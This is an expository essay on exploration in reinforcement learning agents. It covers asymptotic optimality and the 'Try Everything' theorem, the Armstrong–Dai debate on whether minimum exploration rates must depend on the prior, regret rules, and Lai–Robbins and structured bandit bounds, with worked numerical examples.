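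BayesExp, another agent, estimates how much it would learn from the most informative course of action available. Whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it follows that course for an effective horizon. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward. The exploratory phases become rarer because its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken.

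Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal when its horizon stays bounded. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) define an "expedition" of each length as the most informative plan for that number of steps. At every step, Inq follows each expedition with a small probability, which is higher when Inq expects to gain more information from it. Inq makes a new random decision at each step of an expedition, because committing to long expeditions in advance would make its value plunge whenever it started one.

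Information gain here measures how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. It is the logarithm of each environment's new weight divided by its old weight, averaged using the new weights. In Armstrong's example, where the odds on Hell are 101 to 1, outputting 1 would yield about 6.7 bits if the world were Heaven and 0.01 bits if it were Hell. The expected gain from outputting 1 is about 0.08 bits, and outputting 0 yields no information.

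Inq starts a one-step expedition with a probability equal to the expected gain times a constant, up to a maximum of one half. If the constant is 1, Inq outputs 1 with a probability of at least 8 per cent per step. This probability doesn't fall while Inq outputs 0, because its beliefs don't change, so the chance that it outputs 1 within 100 steps is more than 99.9 per cent. Doing so saves Inq from a lifetime of tiny rewards if it is in Heaven, but ruins it if it is in Hell, even though it was 99 per cent sure beforehand that it would be ruined. If Inq's prior odds were a million to one on Hell, it would take longer to output 1, but it would still do so eventually.

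Inq uses its prior to calculate how much it expects to learn, so its exploration isn't strictly a prior-free floor. But the guarantee requires only that the prior have finite total uncertainty and give the true environment some weight, however small. In that sense Inq meets requirement (a) for a very wide range of priors. It doesn't meet (b), because expected danger never reduces its probability of exploring.

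### Why such an agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that no agent can keep Inq's guarantee and still avoid danger, under one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value of 1 means full reward forever. Under No Heaven, the agent's value never approaches 1, whatever the agent does. Full reward may still occur infinitely often. For example, an environment that withholds reward on every tenth step satisfies the assumption.

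The central step is the "Try Everything" lemma. It applies to any situation that a program could recognize from the agent's history, any policy that a program could compute, and any number of steps *m*. If the situation recurs forever, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy for *m* steps in a row from that situation.

Suppose a robot often finds itself on a clifftop. It has driven five steps towards the edge three times, surviving each time, and it never does so again. Now consider a second environment, identical to the real one except that completing a fourth run brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. This environment is computable if the real one is, because its program only needs to count the runs as well. The robot never makes the fourth run, so it sees the same things in both environments.

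In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the robot is one step away from completing its fourth run. The robot gets the same value as in the real environment, which is below 1 by some margin under the No Heaven assumption. If the robot is in that position infinitely often, the gap between these values doesn't shrink to zero, so the robot isn't strongly optimal in the second environment. This contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal in every computable environment, so it must complete a fourth run. By the same reasoning, it must complete a fifth, a sixth and so on.

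Cohen and colleagues also have to show that the robot keeps getting within one step of completing the run, which they do by building up from shorter runs. The argument applies directly to one-step runs, so the robot makes them infinitely often. It is then infinitely often one step away from completing a two-step run, so the argument applies to those as well, and eventually to runs of any length.

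The second environment is like the one in the dogmatic prior, except that a departure brings endless reward instead of endless punishment. In both cases, no amount of ordinary experience counts against the possibility. The proof also doesn't depend on the prior weight of the second environment. Even if the robot considers it less likely than one in a trillion, the robot has to check in order to have a guarantee in every computable environment.

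Leike and colleagues had made the same point informally in 2016, noting that an asymptotically optimal agent must enter every trap because any of them could contain treasure. One of the three researchers who proved the 2020 theorems had faced a similar problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing out enormously.

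### Every event happens or goes out of reach

The first theorem follows from the lemma. Call an event accessible infinitely often if some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, brings about the event with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, a strongly optimal agent follows that policy from that situation infinitely often. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after *n* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts, and it tends to zero as *n* grows.

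Therefore, if a strongly optimal agent acts in an environment that satisfies No Heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1 (Theorem 1). This applies to good and bad events alike, including the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it sees. The theorem covers any definition that picks out a set of histories.

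The other possibility, that destruction becomes inaccessible, sounds like safety but usually isn't. For an agent acting in the real world, the means of destroying itself are mostly ordinary ones. A driver can steer off the road and a cook can start a fire. An agent that has permanently lost every such opportunity has probably lost most of its ability to do anything else, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. (They allow that a chess program which can't destroy itself is not incapacitated in any interesting sense.)

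Theorem 2 gives a similar result for weakly optimal agents: every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that the situation in which the agent could cause it no longer takes up a lasting share of its time. Such an agent can keep avoiding a danger that it meets only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not one that it meets every day.

The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that will receive full reward forever gains nothing by experimenting. People could in principle give an agent full reward permanently and design it to recognize this, but that would amount to freezing its policy. Cohen and colleagues add that the lemma holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even without the assumption, because of how they explore.

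These theorems go further than the argument from pairs of worlds. In Armstrong's example, a floor that guarantees correction ruins the agent only if it is in Hell. Under these theorems, the agent is ruined in its actual environment, as long as destruction remains reachable there. The environments with hidden treasure need only belong to the class over which the designer wants a guarantee, and the hypothesis class of a universal prior contains them all.

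But the theorems don't give a time scale. An agent could act safely for a trillion steps, only then start exploring, and still be strongly optimal. A designer whose robot will last ten years can't conclude from Theorem 1 that it will destroy itself in that time, and asymptotic optimality doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything useful by then. For a fixed lifetime, the survival arithmetic is a better guide to the danger than either theorem.

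Cohen and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each cell could contain nothing, a wall, a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, or a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step once an agent entered it. A cell had a one in five chance of being a trap, and the agents initially believed the chance was one in four. In results averaged over 20 runs, the three agents explored until they fell into traps, and an agent that left exploration to a trap-avoiding mentor did better.

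The experiment's results are consistent with the theorems but give little evidence of how quickly forced exploration causes harm in other settings. The agents planned only six steps ahead and used approximations of the ideal algorithms. The experiment also had no agent that only maximized expected reward under the same prior, so we can't separate the effect of the extra exploration from the effects of short planning.

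### Do people have to explore like this?

One of the paper's authors presented the result on LessWrong in *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal agent*, and some readers doubted its relevance to ordinary life. One commenter objected that the agent has to do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow. The commenter said they knew the laws wouldn't change, and so could act optimally without exhaustive exploration.

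This correctly identifies what the proof depends on. In a world where the fourth run at the cliff edge brings endless reward, the laws change when the robot gets there. But assigning such worlds a very low probability doesn't remove the problem, because asymptotic optimality applies to every environment in the class, whatever its weight. The designer has to exclude these worlds from the class or give up the guarantee, and either decision relies on a judgment about what the real world is like.

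The author replied that the commenter was only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The example was the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some scientific discovery might make it easy to destroy civilization. If people slowed research in certain fields for that reason, they would be choosing safety and might miss something valuable. The reply doesn't justify the theorem's strange universes, but it shows that the dilemma can arise without them, because scientists can agree completely about the laws of physics and still be uncertain whether a new technology is a blessing or a catastrophe.

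Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, accepted the result but argued that one meaningful kind of exploration is safe. A person who has a good model of the world, and reasonable confidence in it, can look for situations where she is unsure what will happen but confident that it will cause no permanent harm. When Shah tries a new food, for example, he often doesn't know whether he will like it, but he is quite confident that it won't poison him. He noted that this differs from what reinforcement learning researchers usually mean by exploration, and suggested calling it model-based exploration.

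Most human exploration probably does work like this, and an agent that explored only in this way would avoid much of the danger in the survival arithmetic. But it would not meet requirement (a). Under Shah's rule, someone who wrongly believes that all mushrooms are deadly will never try one, so she will never find out that she is wrong. The rule is also only as safe as the agent's model. A diner who is confident that an unfamiliar dish isn't poisonous has no direct evidence about that dish. She is generalizing from what she knows about restaurants, cooks and other customers, and an agent with a different prior could generalize differently from the same cases.

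Another commenter concluded that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement, and wondered what weaker guarantee could still be useful. The author had no good answer beyond the one in the paper, which is to match a mentor's performance. The commenter looked for others but kept returning to maximizing expected utility. That is hard to avoid once the designer wants good results on average rather than in each environment separately, because the average is taken over a prior, a distribution that reflects which environments the agent is likely to face.

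## Must the right amount of exploration depend on the prior?

A designer who gives up on guarantees that hold in every environment can still ask how much exploration is right for the environment the agent is likely to face. In August 2015, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai debated on LessWrong whether anyone can answer that question without a prior. They were discussing Leike and Hutter's result on bad universal priors, published that year in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory.

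### The 2015 exchange

Armstrong thought the result left some hope. An agent that keeps exploring will converge on the true environment if it survives, whatever programming language its prior is based on. He took this to suggest that people might need an agent like AIXI that also balances exploration against exploitation.

Dai, a cryptographer, had long been thinking about priors. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a 2005 mailing-list message in which Dai asked whether induction is unformalizable. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), Dai asked whether prediction with a universal prior is "good enough" for practical purposes, so that an AI built to approximate it would do as well as any other agent people might build. To Dai, Leike and Hutter's result seemed to show that a universal prior isn't good enough for agents that act, and that somebody has to work out which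 prior is the right one.

Dai therefore didn't want Armstrong's exploring agent. An agent that is sure to converge whatever its prior must try every course of action at some point, including those that will probably kill it or destroy the universe. Dai preferred an ordinary expected utility maximizer with a better prior, so that it would explore or hold back in ways that people would find reasonable.

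Armstrong replied that neither of the agents available at the time was satisfactory. The universal explorer would work everything out if it survived, but it would almost certainly kill itself. AIXI with a bad prior would survive for a long time but never escape its false beliefs. He wrote that the ideal would be "a way of establishing the minimal required exploration rate".

Dai asked whether he meant an exploration rate that would hold for any prior, and doubted that this could be right. A bad prior can make AIXI explore too much as well as too little, and some experiments are worth doing only if a particular theory is improbable enough. With the correct prior, the agent would explore and exploit optimally without a required minimum.

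Armstrong answered that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior are equivalent in theory, so what matters is which one people can choose well. He suspected, though he called this only an impression, that finding a rate that gives good results for generic priors is easier than being sure that generic priors lead to good rates.

### An experiment that might destroy the universe

In Dai's example, two theories of physics, P1 and P2, both fit every observation so far. An experiment would tell them apart, but it would also destroy the universe if P1 is true.

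Dai gave no numbers, but it is easy to put some in. Let *p* be the probability of P1, *L* the loss if the universe ends, and *B* the benefit of confirming P2. If leaving the experiment alone is worth 0, running it is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

on average. This is positive only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose the loss is a million times the benefit, which puts the threshold very close to one in a million. A worried physicist who gives P1 a probability of 1 in 10,000 expects to lose about 99*B* by running the experiment, and should refuse. A confident physicist who gives P1 a probability of 1 in 100 million expects to gain 0.99*B*, and should go ahead. Both have seen the same data and made no mistake in using it. Any rule that gives them the same instruction will be wrong given the beliefs of one of them.

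In practice they would look for safer tests first. Suppose they can make harmless measurements with a possible result that is twice as likely under P2 as under P1, and they get that result every time. The worried physicist needs seven of these results before the dangerous experiment is worth running, and the confident one needs none. A colleague who started at 1 in 100 would need 14. The right number of safe tests therefore also depends on the prior, but only mildly, since making P1 a hundred times more probable adds about seven measurements. When there are no safe tests, only the dangerous experiment can bring the physicists closer to agreement.

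Dai wrote that the decision must depend on the *correct* prior, which need not be the agent's own. Suppose a designer has good reason to assign P1 a probability of 1 in 100 million, while the agent starts at 1 in 10,000 because of a quirk in its programming language. The designer could order the agent to run the experiment, and would be right to do so whatever the agent believed. The right amount of exploration can therefore be independent of the agent's prior. But it still depends on the designer's prior, because the designer needed a probability for P1 to decide on the order, and a designer with a different probability would have given a different order.

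### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for people who can't or won't assign probabilities. The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome of running Dai's experiment is a loss of *L* and the worst outcome of not running it is 0, so an agent that follows this rule never runs it, which amounts to a floor of zero.

Another rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. Suppose the agent runs the experiment with probability *q*. If P1 is true, it should have left the experiment alone, and its expected regret is *qL*. If P2 is true, it should have run the experiment, and its expected regret is (1 − *q*)*B*. Raising *q* increases the regret under P1 and reduces the regret under P2, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

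*qL* = (1 − *q*)*B*, which gives *q* = *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Nobody in the 2015 thread proposed this rule, which is a standard one applied here to Dai's example. The fraction is the same as the threshold for *p*, but here it is the chance that the agent runs the experiment. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the agent chooses at random and runs the experiment with a probability of about one in a million.

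| Chance of running the experiment | Worried physicist's expected gain | Confident physicist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | −99*B* | 0.99*B* |
| One half | −49.5*B* | 0.495*B* |
| One in a million | −0.0001*B* | 0.000001*B* |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

The lottery does little harm to either physicist because it hardly ever leads to exploration. An agent that never runs the experiment has a worst-case regret of *B*, and the lottery reduces this to 0.999999*B*. The agent also has to hold the lottery only once and stick to the result. If it held a new one at every step, it would have a 63 per cent chance of running the experiment within a million steps.

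Even this rule requires considerable outside knowledge, because someone has to estimate the stakes and list the theories. If the loss were only a thousand times the benefit, the agent should run the experiment about one time in a thousand. The answer also changes if the list includes a third theory, P3, under which the universe will end *unless* somebody runs the experiment, perhaps because it would reveal a danger in time to prevent it. If P3 is true, the expected regret is (1 − *q*)*L*. With P3 included, *q* = ½ minimizes the largest expected regret, so adding one theory raises the probability of running the experiment from one in a million to one half.

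The rule gives P3 this influence no matter how improbable it is. A designer can avoid the coin toss only by leaving P3 off the list, presumably because it is too improbable to take seriously, and that is a judgment about prior weights. A universal prior would include counterparts of P3 for almost any experiment.

The lottery also corresponds to a definite belief about P1. An agent that maximizes expected reward will randomize only when it considers the options equally good. In the original example, with just P1 and P2, this happens when *p* = *B*/(*B* + *L*). An agent that follows the regret rule therefore behaves like a Bayesian who assigns P1 a probability of about one in a million and breaks the tie by lottery. If physicists doubled their estimate of the damage, the implied probability of P1 would fall by half, although they would have learned nothing about whether P1 is true.

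### A case without danger

An agent's best amount of exploration can depend on its prior even when exploring is harmless. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action 0 always yields a reward of ½. Action 1 yields nothing before some step *i* and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent doesn't know *i*, and action 1 may never yield a reward. When the agent tries action 1 and gets nothing, it loses only the ½ it would have received from action 0.

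The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. Its prior assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward. It spreads the other ½ over the possible starting steps, giving step *i* a probability of 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)), which is ¼ for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on.

If the agent never tries action 1, it gets a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0, keeps to it if it pays, and otherwise returns to action 0 for good. That plan is worth

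0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point.

It doesn't explore for long. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never pays" to 102/103. From then on, a plan that includes another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

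which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. Applying the same bound to earlier steps shows that a failed try at step 8 or later is always the agent's last. It therefore makes at most nine tries in its life, even if action 1 would have started to pay at step 1,000.

Now raise the prior weight on "never pays" to 0.99 and scale down the other weights in proportion. If action 1 never pays, an agent that tries it gets nothing at that step and at best ½ at every later step, which is worth 0.45. In every other case it gets at most 1. When the agent is about to make its first try, its plan is therefore worth at most

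0.99 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.4555.

Again this is less than ½, so the agent should not try action 1. Waiting doesn't change the calculation, because action 0 yields ½ in every case and gives the agent no information about action 1, so the agent never explores.

The switch comes at a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91. At least one try is worthwhile only below that weight. For a discount factor of γ, the switch comes at 1/(2 − γ), so a more patient agent with γ = 0.99 would explore unless it put a weight of more than 100/101 on "never pays". But for any γ below 1, some prior is pessimistic enough to rule out exploration.

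The two agents have the same actions and discounting, and the same history until one of them explores. A floor may depend on these three things but not on the prior weights, so it has to be the same for both agents. But the Bayes-optimal number of tries is between one and nine for one agent and zero for the other.

Theorists have disagreed about whether stopping exploration like this is a fault. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and treated such failures as an obstacle to a theory of universal agents. Cohen and colleagues, who proved what happens to agents that never stop exploring, think it seems reasonable for AIXI to decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk.

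Exploration potential, Leike's measure of how much exploration an agent still has to do, also depends on the weights. Each environment in the class has a best policy, and there may be a gap between what that policy would really earn there and what the agent currently estimates it would earn. Exploration potential is the average of these gaps, weighted by the agent's current beliefs.

In Armstrong's Heaven and Hell, an agent with odds of 101 to 1 on Hell estimates that always outputting 1 is worth about 0.01, whereas in Heaven it is worth 1. Multiplying this gap of 0.99 by Heaven's weight of 0.0098 gives a contribution of 0.0097. Hell contributes nothing, because the agent is right about the value of always outputting 0. At even odds, an agent with the same two hypotheses and the same history would have a total of 0.25, about 26 times as much.

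Exploring just enough to bring this quantity to zero is right only for asymptotic optimality, though Leike presents it as the essence of exploring "the right amount". In Armstrong's example, the agent can bring the quantity to zero only by outputting 1, at either set of odds, and the measure ignores how bad that would be in Hell.

### Would the correct prior make a minimum needless?

Dai's claim that an agent with the correct prior needs no minimum amount of exploration is nearly true by definition. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the prior, so if the prior is correct, forced exploration cannot raise the expected reward. In the example with a weight of 0.99 on "never pays", forcing the agent to try action 1 at step 0 reduces its value from 0.5 to about 0.453.

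However, an agent with the correct prior can still fail requirement (a), which is to eventually correct every false belief that reduces its reward. Suppose a designer puts 1,000 copies of the pessimistic agent into worlds drawn at random from its own prior, so the prior is correct by construction. In about 990 of those worlds, action 1 never yields any reward. In the other ten or so, it yields double what the agent is getting, at least from some step onwards, but the agents in those worlds never discover this.

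Dai's approach accepts the losses in those ten worlds because the tries needed to avoid them would, on average and after discounting, lose more than they gained. Armstrong's minimum exploration rate was meant to free an agent stuck in this way. So the two disagreed partly about the purpose of exploration. Once the prior is right, a minimum rate doesn't help to get the best average result, but someone who wants the agent to find the truth in every world may still want one.

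Dai raised the issue again some years later, in the comments on *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal agent*, asking why designers shouldn't aim for Bayes-optimality if asymptotically optimal agents destroy themselves. The paper's author replied that one can't say much about how far a Bayesian agent will explore, because "it all depends on its prior", and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent makes a better trade-off between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right one. The author wanted to add human "parents" who could guide the agent to situations where the trade-off is less severe.

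This is a good reply to anyone who recommends Bayes-optimality with any universal prior, but in 2015 Dai had asked for something better than a universal prior. It still shows that Dai's proposal gives no practical guidance until somebody supplies the prior, and other commenters in the 2015 thread doubted that a uniquely correct one exists.

### Is changing the rate the same as changing the prior?

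If almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, Armstrong's claim of equivalence looks at least half right, because a designer could get almost any pattern of exploration by choosing a suitable prior. Leike and Hutter state two precise versions of this as corollaries of their theorem about the dogmatic prior, under which the agent expects zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy.

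Corollary 8 applies to an agent that may live forever. For any computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a universal prior under which, in every environment, every Bayes-optimal agent earns within that margin of what the policy would earn.

The proof relies on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 459 steps, so if the agent copies the policy for that long, its later actions will change its value by less than 0.01. There are finitely many possible histories of up to 459 steps, so the policy's expected future reward has a minimum across them, and this minimum is above zero. Leike and Hutter set the dogmatic prior's threshold below this minimum, so the threat keeps the agent following the policy for all 459 steps.

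In Corollary 9, an agent with a finite lifetime copies the policy exactly until the end of its life, and the policy doesn't have to be computable. Leike and Hutter title it "With Finite Lifetime Every Policy is an AIXI".

Suppose a designer wants an agent to do what AIXI would do, except that at every hundredth step it must try the next action on a list. Corollary 9 applies if the agent has a finite lifetime, though Corollary 8 doesn't, because AIXI isn't computable. By Corollary 9, some universal prior makes exactly this behaviour Bayes-optimal. Another makes it optimal to try a new action at every step, which supports Dai's remark that a bad prior can cause too much exploration. In both cases the agent explores mainly because it expects to lose all future reward if it doesn't, rather than out of interest in the results.

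Corollary 8 compares values only from the agent's first step, so it doesn't show how closely the agent follows the policy in, say, its second year, when the discounted rewards barely affect the original total.

Both corollaries also concern deterministic policies. One commenter objected to Armstrong that standard AIXI is deterministic, whereas the usual exploration methods, such as epsilon-greedy and softmax, are random. In softmax, the agent is more likely to choose actions that look better.

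The objection is correct, though in many cases a designer could get around it. At each step, an agent could read the next two digits of π and explore if both were zero. As far as anyone can tell, it would explore at about 1 per cent of steps in no obvious pattern, but its policy would be deterministic and computable. Real randomness still matters when the environment might predict the agent's schedule. It also matters for the regret rule in Dai's example. If an agent uses fixed digits to settle the lottery, it is certain either to run the experiment or not to run it, so its worst-case regret is *L* or *B*.

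Converting a prior into a single exploration rate raises a more serious problem. Another reply to Armstrong pointed out that a prior can make an agent explore more after one series of inputs and less after another, which a fixed rate can't do. For example, a diner may sensibly try more new restaurants after several good discoveries and fewer after food poisoning, but a fixed 10 per cent chance of choosing at random would be the same in both cases.

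A designer could let the exploration rate vary with the history, but then the rule would no longer be simple. With two actions and two possible responses from the environment, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, different histories of just ten steps, and each could have its own rate. A table of these rates might match the exploration that a prior produces, but filling it in well would require much the same judgments as choosing the prior.

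A prior alone doesn't determine the amount of exploration either, because agents can use the same beliefs differently. The forum post *geometric exploration arithmetic exploitation* describes three ways to choose an action given the same distribution over environments. An agent can maximize expected reward, take the action most likely to be the best, or use Thompson sampling.

In Armstrong's example, the prior odds are 101 to 1 on Hell. The agent that maximizes expected reward outputs 0 forever, and so does the one that takes the action most likely to be best. The Thompson sampler draws Heaven about once in 102 draws, and then outputs 1. So the same prior can lead to no exploration or to exploration that will almost surely happen eventually.

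Armstrong accepted that the rate and the prior would differ in practice, but maintained that they are equivalent given unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the actual environment. A designer who had both could adjust the rate or the prior until the agent did well, but could also just tell the agent what to do, since nothing would be left to discover. Armstrong also argued, more practically, that people can more easily understand how a simple exploration rate will affect an agent's actions. That helps when someone has to check a design, but a simple rate can't distinguish a harmless experiment from a fatal one.

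Armstrong's impression is that a rate that works for generic priors would be easier to find than a good prior. In Dai's example, however, finding such a rate still requires choosing a prior. Suppose half of the generic priors put P1 at 1 in 10,000 and half put it at 1 in 100 million. Expected gain is linear in *p*, so any rate's average result over these priors equals its result under their average, about 1 in 20,000. The best rate for the group is therefore zero, the same as for someone who holds that average prior. If the group had contained only confident physicists, the best rate would have been to run the experiment every time.

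His impression is more plausible for choices like the one in Cohen and colleagues' example. An agent that tries action 1 with probability 1/*t* at step *t* will, with probability 1, eventually discover that the action yields reward, if it ever does. If it never does, the agent loses on average less than four of the 500 units of reward it could have earned over the first thousand steps. This schedule isn't optimal for either of the two priors, but an agent with either one loses very little in the long run by following it.

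## Is there a prior-free minimum when mistakes can be undone?

Armstrong's hope for an exploration rate that works with any prior is most plausible where a bad choice loses a little reward but does no lasting damage. For that setting, theorems from 1985 and 1997 already gave the minimum exploration a reliable method needs, and their formulas contain no prior weights.

The setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward from the option it picks. The reward probabilities never change, so when the agent picks badly, it loses the difference between that option's average reward and the best option's, then faces the same choice again in the next round.

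### The Lai and Robbins bound

An agent that always plays machine A has no regret if A is the best machine. A useful minimum has to exclude methods like this, which do well under one possible reward distribution by ignoring the others. *Optimal Learning for Structured Bandits* (Van Parys and Golrezaei, 2020) gives the usual condition, which is that a policy must be "uniformly good". This means that its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, *T*, whichever of the possible reward distributions is the true one.

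Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a uniformly good policy must, when *T* is large, try each inferior option at least about

ln *T* / KL(inferior, best)

times on average. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution count as evidence against another. For an option that really succeeds with probability *p*, and a rival hypothesis that it succeeds with probability *q*, it is

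KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose machine A pays out 60 per cent of the time and machine B 50 per cent. A failure of B is 1.25 times as likely at a payout rate of 50 per cent as at 60 per cent, and a success is 1.2 times as likely at 60 per cent as at 50 per cent. Successes and failures are equally common, so they nearly cancel out and leave an average of 0.0204 units of evidence per try. Over *T* = 10,000 rounds, ln *T* is 9.21, so the agent must try B about 9.21/0.0204, or 450, times. It loses about 45 units of reward by doing so, out of a possible 6,000. If A paid out 90 per cent of the time, each try would give an average of 0.511 units of evidence, and about 18 tries would be enough.

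Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) give a short proof in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. They compare the real world with a second one, where A's mean reward is still 0.6 but B's is 0.61. A uniformly good agent must play A on nearly every round in the first world and B in the second. A's odds are the same in both worlds, so all the evidence that tells them apart has to come from B, at a rate of KL(0.5, 0.61) per try.

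The proof then uses the general result that the expected number of tries of B in the first world, times the evidence per try, is at least the KL divergence between the shares of rounds that the agent spends on B in the two worlds. That share is close to 0 in the first world, and in the second it falls short of 1 by hardly more than 1/*T*, because the agent may play A only a slowly growing number of times. The divergence is therefore about ln *T*. Repeating the argument with 0.601, 0.6001 and so on in place of 0.61 lowers the evidence per try toward KL(0.5, 0.6), which gives the bound.

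The proof does not use the probability of the second world. An agent that gives that world a prior probability of one in a million must make the same 450 tries as an agent that gives it one half, if both are to be uniformly good.

The bound describes long-run regret and can be a poor guide to the first few thousand rounds. In one of Garivier and colleagues' examples, the best option succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the runner-up 4 per cent. The formula would require about 6,100 tries of the runner-up in the first 1,000 rounds, which is impossible. Early on, no method can distinguish the options, and a sensible one tries them all about equally often, so its regret grows almost in proportion to time. Regret slows to logarithmic growth only once the agent has largely identified the best option. Garivier and colleagues warn that in applications with many options, the agent may never reach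 this last phase.

The required number of tries also depends on the true success rates, which the agent doesn't know. It can estimate them as it goes, or follow a fixed schedule that explores enough whatever the rates are, such as trying every option at least √*t* times by step *t*. In a million rounds that means 1,000 tries of B, which lose 100 units out of 600,000. This is more exploration than a uniformly good policy allows in the very long run, but the average loss per round still tends to zero. Because the agent samples every option infinitely often, its beliefs will eventually converge on the true rates if its prior gives them some weight. That satisfies requirement (a), and requirement (b) is satisfied automatically because there are no traps, so the answer to Armstrong's question is yes in the bandit problem.

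### What known structure saves

Lai and Robbins assumed that one option's rewards give no information about another's, but often they do. A seller testing prices knows that raising the price won't attract more buyers, and two drugs with similar ingredients probably have similar effects. Todd Graves and Lai extended the bound to such cases in 1997. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere, 2017) develops Graves and Lai's result for almost any structure and describes its solution as a set of "minimal exploration rates", nearly the same phrase Armstrong had used two years earlier.

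The rates solve an optimization problem. Let η(*x*) ln *T* be the number of times the agent tries option *x*, and let Δ(*x*) be the reward it loses each time. Call a possible world λ "confusing" if the truly best option gives exactly the same rewards in λ as in reality, but some other option is better still. An agent that plays only the best option can never rule out such a world. The problem is to

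minimize Σ η(*x*) Δ(*x*), subject to Σ η(*x*) KLₓ(λ) ≥ 1 for every confusing λ,

where both sums run over all options and KLₓ(λ) is the evidence against λ from one try of *x*. In words, the agent must gather enough evidence against every confusing world, and should do so as cheaply as possible. With unrelated options the solution is η(*x*) = 1/KL, which is the original bound.

Suppose five machines in a row have success rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. If the rates could be anything, then over 10,000 rounds the agent would need about 450 tries of each machine next to the best one and 50 tries of each machine at the ends. It would lose about 120 successes compared with always choosing the best machine. If the agent knows that the rates rise to a single peak and then fall, the first machine could be the best only if the second also had a rate above 0.6, and the agent's tries of the second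 machine already rule that out. Combes and colleagues report that under this structure only the neighbours of the best option need a number of tries that grows like ln *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. In this example, the loss falls to about 90 successes.

Structure can also make it worth trying an option the agent already knows is inferior, if the result is informative about other options. Van Parys and Golrezaei point out that the most popular methods, including Thompson sampling, stop trying an option once they have found it inferior, so they can't take full advantage of structure.

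Sometimes the minimum rate is zero. If the agent knows that the two machines' rates add up to 1.1, then once it learns that A pays 0.6, it also knows that B pays 0.5, and no confusing world is left. The same happens if the agent knows that no machine can pay more than 0.6. Garivier and colleagues cite work showing that an agent that knows the best average reward, but not which option provides it, can keep its total regret below a fixed limit.

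The "structure" is a list of the reward distributions that the designer considers possible, which in a Bayesian agent is the hypothesis class. Degenne, Shao and Koolen (2020), in *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits*, describe it as additional prior information. The minimum depends on which distributions are on the list, but not on the weights the agent gives them. If the agent is certain that the rates add up to 1.1, it needs only a negligible number of tries of B. If it is only 99.9999 per cent certain and any other pair of rates remains possible, it needs all 450.

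### Giving up on the better machine

A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future doesn't respect the bound. Suppose it knows that one machine pays out with probability 0.5, and thinks a new machine is equally likely to be good, paying out with probability 0.7, or bad, paying out with probability 0.3. Each success multiplies the odds that the new machine is good by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should keep playing the new machine only while its probability that the machine is good is above about 0.23, so it gives up once failures outnumber successes by two.

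If the machine is good, the chance that this ever happens is (3/7)², or about 18 per cent. The agent then returns to the familiar machine and stays there forever, forgoing 0.2 per round, because playing it gives no information about the new one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent keeps trying the new machine until failures outnumber successes by four, and the chance of abandoning a good machine falls to 3.4 per cent.

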